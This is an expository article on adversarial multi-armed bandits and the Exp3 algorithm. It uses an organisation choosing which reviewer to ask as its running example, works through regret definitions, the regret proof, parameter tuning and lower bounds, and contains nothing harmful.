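# Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits and Exponential Weights: Choosing Which Unreliable Sources to Ask

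## The problem of choosing whom to ask when reliability can change

In the multi-armed bandit problem, studied in statistics and machine learning, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only that option's payoff. The aim is to collect the largest possible total payoff. In the adversarial version, the payoffs may follow any pattern, including one that an opponent has designed to mislead the decision-maker. The standard algorithms for this version use exponential weights. They give each option a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated total payoff, and choose an option at random with probability proportional to its weight.

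Suppose an organisation has ten reviewers and a stream of questions, and can put each question to only one reviewer. Before the next question arrives, it finds out how good the answer was and scores it 1 if correct, 0 if wrong, and something in between if partly right. Each reviewer is a source (an "arm" in the literature), the algorithm that decides whom to ask is the learner, each question is a round, and the score is the reward. K is the number of sources and T is the number of rounds, so a year with 1,000 questions has K = 10 and T = 1,000. Some papers use losses instead, where the loss is 1 minus the reward.

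The problem can be drawn as a table with ten rows, one per reviewer, and 1,000 columns, one per question. Each cell holds the score that the reviewer would earn on that question. For each question, the learner chooses one reviewer and earns the score in that cell. Under bandit feedback, it sees only that cell, whereas under full information it would then see the whole column. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates full information with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see every stock's price in the evening.

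Getting every reviewer's answer instead of just one makes a large difference. Suppose all ten reviewers answered every yes-or-no question, and one of them never made a mistake. The organisation could follow the majority of the reviewers who had not yet erred. Each time that majority was wrong, at least half of those reviewers would be eliminated, so the organisation would make at most three mistakes, however many questions came. It cannot use this method when it gets only one answer per question.

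Bandit feedback also creates a conflict between exploration and exploitation. After three questions each, one reviewer may have three right answers and another only one. Sending everything to the first reviewer exploits what the organisation knows, but that is very little, because someone who is right 60% of the time gets three out of three about once in five tries. Asking the others again would improve the estimates but also produce some worse answers.

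### Reviewers whose accuracy never changes

The statistical version of the problem came first. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered a player with two coins and a fixed number of tosses, who gets a dollar for every head. Each coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, and the player knows neither chance. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can earn as much as 50 cents less per toss, on average, than one who always tosses the better coin. Keeping a coin after heads and switching after tails reduces this worst-case loss to about 17 cents per toss in the long run. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero. The player tosses each coin at scheduled times that become increasingly rare, regardless of the results, and otherwise tosses the coin with the higher average so far.

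That left open how rare the scheduled tosses should be and how fast the loss could shrink. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, answered the second question for a broad class of distributions. They studied regret, the expected total reward from always using the best source minus the learner's expected total. They constructed rules whose regret grows in proportion to ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and proved that no rule that does reasonably well on every problem in the class can improve on this.

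Their result also implies that a good rule asks an inferior source about ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence times, where the divergence measures how easily the two sources can be told apart from data. If one reviewer is right 80% of the time and another 90%, the divergence is about 0.044. By this formula, the weaker reviewer gets about 156 of the first 1,000 questions and about 207 of the first 10,000. The formula is exact only in the limit, so these figures are rough, but they show how slowly the losses from learning grow. Over the last 9,000 questions, the weaker reviewer gets only about 50 more, which means about five fewer correct answers.

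The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines. Lai and Robbins explain that an ordinary machine with one arm is called a "one-armed bandit" because it takes players' money as effectively as a human bandit would. They imagine a machine with several arms, each with its own unknown distribution of winnings.

### Dropping the assumption

All of this works only if reviewers' accuracy stays constant. Real reviewers tire, gain experience, lose interest and run into questions outside their field. An organisation could try to model these changes, but it would have to know what kind of change to expect.

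In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) made no statistical assumptions about how rewards are generated. They required only that rewards lie in a bounded range, which can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their practical example was a communication network in which a sender chooses a route for each packet of data and learns only that route's transmission cost. They thought it unlikely that any fixed distribution could describe these costs, and argued more generally that the right statistical assumptions may be impossible to find or may not exist.

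In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe a casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round, as maliciously as he likes. He will not set them all to zero, because then nobody would play. The gambler hopes to do about as well as someone who played the best machine in every round.

Surprisingly, this is possible. The 1995 paper gave an algorithm whose average shortfall per round, compared with the best machine, shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3), up to constants. The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), improved the rate to 1/√T and showed that no algorithm can beat it. Game theorists had studied related problems earlier. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite James Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games and a 1968 paper in which Baños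 studied a player who does not know the game and sees only their own payoffs. They regard Baños's problem as exactly equivalent to the adversarial bandit, although researchers took some time to notice the connection.

In the statistical model, each reviewer's row of the table consists of independent draws from a single distribution. The adversarial model allows any number between 0 and 1 in any cell.

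### What to compare the learner with

If the cells can hold anything, no reviewer has a "true" accuracy, and regret needs a new definition. The usual one comes straight from the table. Add up each row, and let Gmax be the largest of the ten totals. Let G be the total that the learner collected. The regret against the best fixed source is

Gmax − G.

If the best reviewer would have scored 820 on the 1,000 questions and the learner scored 770, the regret is 50, or 0.05 per question. Auer and colleagues called this "weak regret" in 2002, though most later authors say "regret". Theorists look for learners whose regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of questions, T, so the regret per question goes to zero as T grows. When the learner chooses at random, theorists usually bound its expected regret.

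A stricter standard would compare the learner with any sequence of reviewers, such as reviewer 3 for the first 400 questions and reviewer 8 for the rest. The most demanding sequence picks the highest score in every column. No learner can keep its regret small against every sequence. Suppose each column has a single 1, in a row picked at random, and 0 everywhere else. Past columns give no information about the next one, so any learner finds the 1 with probability 1/10 and collects about 100 points over 1,000 questions, even if it sees the whole column after each question. The sequence that follows the 1s collects all 1,000. Since the average shortfall over all such tables is 900, the learner's expected shortfall must be at least 900 on at least one of them.

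Auer and colleagues dealt with this by letting their bound grow with the number of times the comparison sequence switches from one source to another. The bound becomes useless for sequences that switch in nearly every round, but no useful bound is possible for those sequences.

The same learner does well on the same random tables when compared with the best fixed reviewer. The luckiest of the ten rows holds about 115 ones, so the regret is only about 15. That regret is entirely due to luck, since all ten reviewers had the same chance of getting each 1. Lai and Robbins would have counted no regret, because they compared the learner with the source that is best in expectation, whereas the adversarial definition uses the source that turned out best.

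This is one reason why adversarial guarantees are of order √T and not ln T. In 2002, Auer and colleagues put more weight on another reason. Lai and Robbins fix the sources' distributions and then let T grow, so even a tiny gap in accuracy eventually shows. An adversarial guarantee has to hold for each T separately, including for sources whose accuracy gap depends on T. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 questions and two reviewers, one right 50% of the time and the other 51%. Even if it splits the questions equally, the random error in comparing the reviewers is about as large as the gap. Asking the worse reviewer throughout would mean about 100 fewer correct answers, which is the square root of 10,000. Neither reviewer is malicious, but a guarantee that holds for every table has to cover this case too, so its rate is slower.

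Regret is measured against the best single source, so **if every source is bad, a learner with small regret does about as badly as the best of them.** When the best of ten reviewers is right on 30% of the questions, the learner will be right on about 30% too. A learner with small regret may also have missed gains from switching between sources. Suppose one reviewer is right on only the first 500 of 1,000 questions, a second is right on only the last 500, and the other eight are always wrong. The best fixed reviewer scores 500. A learner that also scores 500 has zero regret, although switching once, after question 500, would have scored 1,000.

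### Two kinds of adversary

The "adversary" is whatever produces the scores, and it need not be a person or have intentions. An oblivious adversary fills in the whole table of scores before the first question. An adaptive adversary fills in one column each round, and those scores can depend on whom the learner asked in earlier rounds. Neither can use the learner's current choice when setting the current scores.

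The oblivious model fits reviewers who are careless on Friday afternoons, because their carelessness doesn't depend on whom the learner has asked. It also fits a gradual shift in the subject of the questions. The adaptive model is needed when being asked changes a reviewer's reliability, as when a reviewer gets sloppy after a long run of questions or sharper with practice. Slivkins gives a commercial example in which a discount on a new product may lead people to try it and grow to like it, after which more of them will pay full price.

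Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary because Gmax adds up scores from the actual table, which the learner's own choices helped to shape. If the learner had asked reviewer 3 every time, reviewer 3's row might have held different numbers. In 1995, Auer and colleagues admitted that the definition is "a bit strange" in this case. Slivkins describes an extreme version with two sources, where the other source looks better whichever one the learner sticks with.

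The comparison still makes sense when the learner's choices hardly affect the sources. It is also useful in game theory, where, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, equilibrium is also defined by whether a player could gain by deviating while the opponent does not react. It is the wrong measure for sources that react strongly to being chosen.

These definitions are still in use. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) applies bandit methods to the problem of attaching reliable error margins to predictions, and it uses the same two kinds of feedback, the same two adversaries and regret against the best arm in hindsight. When the adversary is adaptive, the paper averages the regret over the adversary's random choices as well as the learner's.

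### Why the learner must randomise

A deterministic learner always makes the same choice after the same history. Deterministic rules include asking the sources in turn, asking whichever source has the best average so far with a fixed way of breaking ties, and the rule of scheduled tosses that Robbins proposed for coins.

An adversary who knows a learner's deterministic rule can predict which source it will ask next, give that source 0 and give every other source 1. The learner then earns nothing. With two sources and 100 questions, the adversary gives out 100 points, so the better source has at least 50. With two sources, the regret is thus at least half the number of questions, however long the process runs. This lower bound rises with more sources. With ten sources and 1,000 questions, the adversary gives out 9,000 points, so the best source has at least 900. In general, with K sources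 and T questions, the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K).

Because the rule is deterministic, the adversary can simulate the whole run and write out the table before the first question, without watching the learner. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) derives the need for a randomised learner from an adaptive adversary, but an oblivious one, which fixes the table in advance, is enough. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that the distinction between the two kinds of adversary matters only once the learner randomises.

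No deterministic rule can guarantee sublinear regret on every table, but such a rule may still do well in practice. Few pools of reviewers would happen to produce a table that defeats it, and Robbins's rule works well on the problem it was built for.

Randomising helps because the adversary may know the learner's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. With a single question and two reviewers, a learner that flips a fair coin has an expected reward equal to the average of the two scores, so its expected regret is at most 1/2. If the learner were predictable, the adversary could force a regret of 1.

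Flipping a fair coin every round is not enough, though, because it ignores past scores. If one reviewer scores 1 on every question and the other always scores 0, the coin-flipper earns about 50 of a possible 100 points, and its regret is again half of T. The learner has to favour sources that have done well while keeping its choices unpredictable, and it sees only one score per round. Exp3, Auer and colleagues' algorithm for this task, combines random choice with exponential weights.

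## Exponential weights when only the chosen source is scored

Researchers developed exponential weights before Exp3, first for full information, where the idea is easier to understand. Following the majority of the reviewers who have not yet erred fails once every reviewer has made a mistake, because nobody is left to follow.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) replaced elimination with a reduction in weight. Every reviewer starts with weight 1. For each yes-or-no question, the learner adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. Whenever that answer is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of each reviewer who gave it by a fixed number β, where 0 ≤ β < 1. With β = 0, this is the old elimination rule. With a larger β, a reviewer who errs loses influence but can still affect later answers.

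The proof that this works is short, and the proof for Exp3 has the same structure. Take ten reviewers and β = 1/2. Each time the learner errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That part is then cut in half, so the total falls to three quarters of its previous value or less. After M mistakes by the learner, the total is at most 10 × (3/4)^M. A reviewer who has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m, and one reviewer's weight can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives

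M ≤ 8.0 + 2.41m.

If the best reviewer makes 20 mistakes, the learner makes at most 56, however many questions there are and whatever order they come in.

Moving β closer to 1 lowers the factor from 2.41 towards 2, but no deterministic rule can get below 2 in general. If two reviewers always disagree, an adversary can make the rule wrong every time, while the better reviewer is wrong at most half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth removed this factor with a randomised learner, which picks one reviewer with probability proportional to weight and gives that reviewer's answer. With a suitable β, its long-run rate of mistakes can be as close as desired to that of the best reviewer.

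Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the method from right-or-wrong answers to any loss between 0 and 1. They describe a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let friends place the bets, dividing a fixed stake among them according to how well each has been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, gives source i the share

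p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K),

where w_i is its weight. After seeing all the losses, Hedge multiplies each w_i by β raised to the power of that source's loss. If β is written as e^(−η), then with equal starting weights a source's weight is proportional to exp(−η × its total loss so far), which is where the name "exponential weights" comes from. The number η is the learning rate. A learner that has to pick a single source can use the shares as probabilities, and its expected loss is then the same as the gambler's.

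With a suitable β, Hedge's regret is at most √(2T ln K) + ln K. For 1,000 questions, this bound is about 70 with ten reviewers and only about 124 with a thousand, because it depends on K only through ln K. The starting weights can also be unequal. If an organisation trusts one reviewer from the start and gives that reviewer half of the total weight, the ln K in the bound on regret against that reviewer becomes ln 2. Freund and Schapire assume nothing about the losses except their range, so an adversary may set them after seeing the learner's current shares. For general losses, no algorithm can improve the square-root term by more than a constant factor.

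### Filling in the missing scores

Hedge needs all K losses after every question, but an organisation that puts each question to one reviewer observes only that reviewer's loss.

If the learner fills the blanks with a reward of 0 for everyone it did not ask, the totals mostly measure how often it asked each reviewer. Suppose reviewer A is right 60% of the time and gets 80% of the questions, while reviewer B is right 90% of the time and gets the other 20%. A then averages 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 points per question, and B averages 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A's weight therefore grows faster, and A gets even more of the questions.

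Averaging each reviewer's scores over the questions they answered would fix this if accuracy never changed, but not in the adversarial model, where the questions a reviewer answered may not resemble the rest. If the learner asked B mostly in spring, when B was new to the job, B's average mostly reflects B's accuracy in spring. Regret, however, compares the learner's total with B's total over the whole year.

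Importance weighting solves the problem by dividing each observed score by the probability of observing it. Let x_i(t) be the score that source i would earn on question t, and p_i(t) the probability that the learner asks source i. The estimated score, written with a hat, is

x̂_i(t) = x_i(t) / p_i(t) if the learner asks source i, and 0 otherwise.

Given everything that happened before question t, its expected value is

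E[x̂_i(t)] = p_i(t) × x_i(t)/p_i(t) + (1 − p_i(t)) × 0 = x_i(t).

So the estimate is right on average for every source, including the K − 1 sources that the learner didn't ask. In the example, A's 0.48 points become 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and B's 0.18 points become 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, which are their true accuracies. If a reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of being asked, each answer they give counts ten times, to make up for the nine times out of ten when they aren't asked.

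The calculation requires only that every source has some chance of being asked and that the score x_i(t) does not depend on the current draw. The score may depend on earlier draws, so the estimate is also right on average against an adaptive adversary.

These estimates are noisy. Suppose a reviewer is always right and the learner asks them with probability 0.1. The estimate for a single question is either 0 or 10, although the true score is 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the variance of the estimate is of order 1/p, where p is the probability of asking the source, so it is largest for the sources that the learner rarely asks. Totals are more reliable because the errors partly cancel. Over 1,000 questions, the reviewer's estimated total has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 95.

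### The Exp3 algorithm

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer and colleagues built it from Hedge by replacing the true scores with importance-weighted estimates and adding some uniform exploration. It has one parameter, the exploration rate γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. Every source starts with weight 1. For each question t, the learner does the following:

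1. Compute the probability of asking each source: p_i(t) = (1 − γ) × w_i(t) / (w_1(t) + … + w_K(t)) + γ/K.
2. Draw one source at random with these probabilities and ask it.
3. Observe its score, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Set x̂_i(t) to the score divided by p_i(t) for the source that answered, and to 0 for all others. Then multiply each weight by exp(γx̂_i(t)/K).

Since exp(0) = 1, step 4 changes at most one weight. After any number of questions, a source's weight equals exp(γ/K × its estimated total score). The parameter γ therefore sets both the share of questions that go to a source chosen uniformly at random and the learning rate, γ/K.

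The uniform share gives each source a probability of at least γ/K of being asked. With ten reviewers and γ = 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 questions go to a uniformly random reviewer, or about ten for each. Auer and colleagues explain that without this share, the algorithm might miss a source that starts badly and improves later, because it would have stopped asking that source by then. The minimum probability also keeps every estimated score from exceeding K/γ, so the exponent in step 4 is at most 1 and a single answer can multiply a weight by at most e, about 2.72.

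### Four questions worked by hand

With three sources, A, B and C, and γ = 0.3, the learning rate is 0.3/3 = 0.1, and no source's probability can fall below 0.1. The table shows one possible run of four questions.

| Question | Source asked | Score | Weights afterwards (A, B, C) | Probabilities for the next question (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
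| 1 | A | 1 | 1.350, 1, 1 | 0.382, 0.309, 0.309 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1.350, 1.382, 1 | 0.353, 0.359, 0.288 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 1.350, 1.382, 1 | 0.353, 0.359, 0.288 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 1.350, 1.382, 1.416 | 0.328, 0.333, 0.339 |

On the first question, the learner asks A with probability 1/3 and A is right. The estimated score is 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3, and A's weight becomes exp(0.1 × 3) = 1.350. The total weight is now 3.350, so A's probability is 0.7 × 1.350/3.350 + 0.1 = 0.382. The other two have 0.309 each.

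The learner draws B for the second question, and B is also right. A and B now have identical records of one right answer out of one, but B's weight rises to 1.382, above A's, because the learner was less likely to ask B. B's estimated score is 1/0.309 = 3.237, compared with 3 for A, and exp(0.1 × 3.237) = 1.382. A source with a lower probability gets fewer chances to score, and the larger increase for each success makes up for that in the long run, so B's higher weight doesn't mean that B is the better source. By the fourth question, C's probability has dropped to 0.288, so one right answer takes it from last place to first.

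On the third question, A gives a wrong answer and scores 0. Its estimated score is 0 / 0.353 = 0, so its weight is multiplied by exp(0) = 1. A wrong answer therefore changes no weights, and the learner starts the fourth question with the same probabilities it had before the third. If C had been asked 50 times and been wrong every time, it would still have a weight of 1, the same as a source that had never been asked.

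A failing source's probability falls only when other sources answer correctly. A's probability falls from 0.353 to 0.328 after the fourth question because C's right answer increases the total weight. Suppose A is wrong on each of the next 30 questions, while B and C are always right. The estimated totals of B and C would each grow by 30 on average, and growth of 30 multiplies a weight by e³, or about 20. A's probability would then be about 0.12, close to its minimum of 0.1.

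### Rewards or losses

Many later papers write Exp3 with losses. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present, the learner estimates the loss of the source it asked by dividing the observed loss by the probability of asking that source. It then multiplies the source's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss). The probabilities are proportional to the weights, with no uniform share.

With η = 0.1 and the same four questions, the first two answers are right and have a loss of 0, so all three sources still have probability 1/3. A's wrong answer on the third question has an estimated loss of 3, which cuts A's weight to exp(−0.3) = 0.741. A's probability falls to 0.270, while B's and C's rise to 0.365 each. C's right answer on the fourth question changes nothing.

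Under full information, the reward and loss versions would be the same algorithm. Reward is 1 minus loss, so switching between them multiplies every weight by the same factor in each round, and this factor cancels out when the learner computes probabilities. Under bandit feedback they differ, because both versions give an estimate of 0 to any source the learner didn't ask, and 0 is the worst possible reward but the best possible loss. Being asked can therefore never lower a source's weight in the reward version or raise it in the loss version. Both kinds of estimate are right on average.

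This explains why the loss version can do without the uniform share. With rewards, a source that gets ahead by luck is asked more often, and each right answer puts it further ahead, so the learner needs the uniform share to keep checking the others. With losses, each mistake by the leading source shifts probability towards the others.

The loss version is also less noisy when the sources are mostly accurate, which is a reason to prefer it in that case. If ten reviewers are each right 90% of the time, most answers have a loss of 0, and the estimated loss is then exactly 0 whether or not the learner asked that reviewer. In the reward version, the estimate for a right answer is 1/p if the learner asked that reviewer and 0 otherwise, where p is the probability of asking them.

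### Why the regret is small

Auer and colleagues proved the following bound for the reward version. As before, G is the learner's total and Gmax that of the best single source, while E stands for the average over the learner's random draws. For any table of scores, any number of questions and any γ,

Gmax − E[G] ≤ (e − 1)γGmax + (K ln K)/γ.

As with weighted majority, the proof tracks the total weight. The total must grow quickly if any one source does well, and it can do so only if the learner scores well, so the learner's score must be close to that of the best source. The case γ = 1 is trivial because the right-hand side is then larger than Gmax, so assume γ < 1.

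**The ratio of total weights.** Let W_t be the total weight just before question t. Each weight is multiplied by exp(γx̂_i(t)/K), so

W_(t+1)/W_t = Σ_i (w_i(t)/W_t) × exp(γx̂_i(t)/K).

Rearranging the formula for the probabilities in step 1 gives w_i(t)/W_t = (p_i(t) − γ/K)/(1 − γ), which lets us write the sum in terms of the probabilities.

**The inequality for e^x.** Exponentials are awkward to add up, so the proof replaces them with something simpler. For every z up to 1,

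e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z².

Here z is γx̂_i(t)/K, which is at most 1 because of the uniform share. The reward version needs exploration for this step. The loss version instead uses e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2, which holds for every z ≥ 0, so its estimates need no upper bound.

After this replacement, the sum contains two expressions that are easy to simplify. The first is Σ_i p_i(t)x̂_i(t). Only the source that answered contributes, and its probability cancels, leaving the score that the learner actually earned on question t. The second is Σ_i p_i(t)x̂_i(t)². One of the two factors of 1/p cancels, which leaves the earned score times the estimated score. Since scores are at most 1, this is no more than the estimated score itself. Dropping the −γ/K from these two expressions can only make the right-hand side larger, so

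W_(t+1)/W_t ≤ 1 + (γ/K)/(1 − γ) × (score earned on question t) + (e − 2)(γ/K)²/(1 − γ) × Σ_i x̂_i(t).

**The telescoping sum.** Now take logarithms and use the fact that ln(1 + z) ≤ z. Adding up ln(W_(t+1)/W_t) over all T questions makes everything cancel except the first and last totals. If Ĝ_i is the estimated total score of source i, the result is

ln(W_(T+1)/W_1) ≤ (γ/K)/(1 − γ) × G + (e − 2)(γ/K)²/(1 − γ) × Σ_i Ĝ_i.

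**The lower bound from one source.** Pick any source j. The final total weight is at least as large as j's own weight, which is exp(γĜ_j/K), and the initial total is K. Therefore

ln(W_(T+1)/W_1) ≥ γĜ_j/K − ln K.

Over the four questions in the table, the total weight grew from 3 to 4.148, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.324. This lies between the lower bound of −0.751, computed using source C, and the upper bound of 0.528. Neither bound is tight after so few questions.

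Putting the two bounds together and rearranging gives

G ≥ (1 − γ)Ĝ_j − (K ln K)/γ − (e − 2)(γ/K) × Σ_i Ĝ_i.

This holds for every sequence of draws. But it compares the learner's real score with estimated totals, which may be far from the true totals in any particular run.

**The expectation.** The last step averages over the learner's draws. Each estimated score is right on average, so each Ĝ_i becomes the true total G_i. No true total exceeds Gmax, so the K of them add up to at most K × Gmax. Choosing j to be the best source gives

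E[G] ≥ (1 − γ)Gmax − (K ln K)/γ − (e − 2)γGmax,

and moving the terms around gives the stated bound.

### What the two terms pay for

The first term, (e − 1)γGmax, has two parts. The first, γGmax, comes from exploration, since a share γ of the questions goes to a source picked uniformly at random, and in the worst case those answers score zero. The second, (e − 2)γGmax, accounts for noise in the estimates. It comes from the squared term in the inequality for e^z, which is large when the estimated scores are large.

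The second term, (K ln K)/γ, accounts for the regret from starting without any knowledge of the sources. The best source begins with only 1/K of the total weight, which gives the factor ln K. Its weight must outgrow the others at a learning rate of γ/K, and dividing by this rate gives the factor K/γ. A smaller γ reduces the regret from exploration and noise but makes the learner slower to act on what it observes.

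With ten reviewers, a best total of 820 out of 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the first term is about 141 and the second about 230. The bound then guarantees an expected total of at least 449, far below the best reviewer's 820. The actual regret may be far smaller, since the bound has to cover every possible table of scores. The bound becomes more useful with more questions, provided that γ is chosen to suit their number.

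Neu's *Easiness in Bandits* gives a condensed proof for the loss version that shows how missing scores increase the regret. The regret is at most (ln K)/η plus η/2 times the expected sum, over all questions and sources, of p_i(t) × (estimated loss)². For a single question, the expected sum over sources equals the sum of all K squared losses, which can be as large as K. If the learner saw every loss, it could use the true losses, and the sum for each question would be a weighted average of squared losses, which is at most 1. Seeing only one score can therefore make the second term up to K times larger, which adds a factor of about √K to the regret after η is tuned.

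### Why the proof needs no assumption about the sources

The proof doesn't require a reviewer's accuracy to be stable or one answer to be independent of the next. Its inequalities hold for any scores between 0 and 1. Probability enters only in the last step, where the randomness comes from the learner's own draws. Those probabilities are known exactly because the learner sets them. Exp3 therefore relies only on its own random number generator, whereas a statistical method relies on its model of the reviewers being correct.

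An adaptive adversary's scores depend on the earlier draws, so the source with the highest total may differ from one run to the next. The argument still works for each source separately, and it shows that the learner's expected total is close to the highest expected total of any single source. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the gap between these two totals "pseudo-regret". It is a weaker measure than expected regret, but the two are equal when the adversary is oblivious.

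The guarantee depends on the organisation following the algorithm, because the probability used in the estimate must be the real probability of getting that source's answer. Suppose reviewer B turns down half of the questions at random, and a manager quietly passes them to reviewer A. If the learner records a score of 0 for B on those questions, B's estimated total will be half of what B would have scored by answering everything. If it records A's answers as B's, B's weight will partly reflect A's work. The learner should count refusals as part of a source's performance only if the organisation wants that.

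### Running Exp3 with many sources

Plain Exp3 goes through all K weights for each question, which takes no noticeable time with ten reviewers but can be slow with millions of options. Chewi, Gerber and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time*, reduced the work per question to order (log K)². Their method keeps the sources sorted by estimated loss, draws a candidate from a rough approximation of the probabilities, and accepts or rejects it so that the final choice follows the exact probabilities. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, found that this doubles the constant in the regret bound, and that simpler methods are faster and avoid the doubling. With a fixed learning rate, only one weight changes per question, so the learner can store the weights at the ends of a binary tree in which every branching point holds the sum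 of the weights below it. The learner walks down the tree to draw a source and back up to update its weight, which takes about 20 steps each way with a million sources. A second method takes constant time on average, regardless of the number of sources. It builds a lookup table for fast draws, rebuilds it every K questions, and corrects for weight changes in between by rejecting some candidates. If there are enough questions for the regret bound to be useful, it needs fewer than 7.4 attempts per draw on average. Sato and Ito use the loss version, and their second method relies on weights never increasing, but the tree works equally well with rewards. To add the uniform share, the learner skips the tree with probability γ and picks a source uniformly at random. Sato and Ito also adapt their methods to Exp4, a variant of Exp3 that learns which advisers to trust. *Efficient Online Proportional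 Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) deals with options that form a grid in several dimensions. For a fixed number of dimensions, its running time per round grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of cells along each side.

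## What learning costs, and how to set the parameters

The regret bound for Exp3 has one term that grows with γ and one that shrinks. To balance them, the organisation needs a number g that is at least as large as Gmax, the best source's total. Since no source can score more than 1 per question, g = T always works. With g in place of Gmax, the bound becomes

(e − 1)γg + (K ln K)/γ.

A sum of this form is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

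γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)g)).

Each term then equals √((e − 1)gK ln K), so the bound is 2√(e − 1) times √(gK ln K). The constant is about 2.62, which Auer and colleagues round up to 2.63. With g = T, the expected regret is at most

2.63√(TK ln K).

For ten sources and 10,000 questions, γ is about 0.037 and the bound is about 1,262, or 0.13 per question. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) gives the bound for the loss version of Exp3 as √(2TK ln K). Its smaller constant makes it a little over half as large. The table shows both bounds for ten sources.

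| Questions | γ (reward version) | Bound, reward version | Per question | Bound, loss version | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 399 | 0.40 | 215 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 1,262 | 0.13 | 679 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 0.014 | 3,193 | 0.05 | 1,717 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 12,620 | 0.01 | 6,786 | 0.01 |

These figures are worst-case ceilings, not forecasts. Suppose the best of ten reviewers is right 82% of the time and the other nine 70%. Picking a reviewer at random for every question would lose about 0.11 correct answers per question compared with always using the best reviewer. That is far below the ceiling of 0.40 for 1,000 questions and slightly below the ceiling of 0.13 for 10,000, so for a pool like this the reward version's guarantee is close to useless until there are well over 10,000 questions.

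Because the bound grows with √T, halving the regret per question takes four times as many questions. Adding sources also increases the number of questions needed. Bringing the reward version's bound down to 0.05 per question takes about 64,000 questions with ten sources and about 166,000 with 20. An organisation should therefore leave out any candidates it already knows are hopeless.

The exact value of γ matters less. If γ is twice or half its best value, one term of the bound doubles and the other halves, so the bound rises by only 25%. A rough guess at the number of questions is therefore good enough. Knowing the range of the scores can help more. If every score lies between 0.6 and 1, the organisation can rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 before applying Exp3, and the regret in the original units is then at most 0.4 times the usual bound.

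### Why no learner can do much better

Auer and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any learner, any number of sources from two upwards and any number of questions, some table of scores makes the expected regret at least

(1/20) × min(√(KT), T).

In the proof, every source but one is a fair coin, right half the time, and none is malicious. The remaining source, picked at random, is right with probability 1/2 + ε. For K sources and T questions, with T ≥ K, ε is (1/4)√(K/T). With ten sources and 10,000 questions, ε is about 0.008, so the good source is right 50.8% of the time. The learner would have to ask that source about 16,000 questions for its advantage to reach two standard errors, but it has only 10,000 questions to divide among all ten sources.

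The proof compares the learner's behaviour with what it would do if all ten sources were fair coins. In that case it would ask each source 1,000 questions on average across the ten. Only answers from the good source can reveal that it is good, and each carries about 2ε² units of information, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A thousand answers therefore carry about 0.125 units, which can raise the average number of questions going to the good source by at most about 2,500. At least 6,500 questions still go to fair coins, and each adds about 0.008 to the regret, for a total of about 51. The general formula gives only 16 here because its constant, 1/20, also has to cover the case of two sources.

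A regret of 51 in 10,000 questions is small, and the loss version's ceiling of 679 is 13 times as high. The lower bound matters mainly because it shows how regret grows. Under full information, Hedge's bound for the same ten sources and 10,000 questions is about 217, because it lacks the factor √K, which is unavoidable under bandit feedback. If there are as many sources as questions, the lower bound is T/20, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. With an infinite pool, learning can be impossible however many questions there are. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, give the example of an infinite pool in which exactly one source ever scores, and it could be any of them.

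### Removing the logarithm

Apart from constants, Exp3's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(ln K), which is about 1.5 for ten sources and 2.6 for a thousand. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, closed this gap with an algorithm called INF, for "implicitly normalized forecaster". It estimates scores by importance weighting, as Exp3 does, but converts the estimated totals into probabilities differently. If V_i is the estimated total reward of source i, the version of INF that closes the gap uses

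p_i = (η/(C − V_i))² + γ/K.

The number C is larger than all the estimated totals, and the algorithm adjusts it after each question so that the probabilities add up to 1. There is no formula for C, which explains the word "implicitly", but a computer can find it quickly. With suitable parameters, the expected regret against an oblivious adversary is at most 8√(TK).

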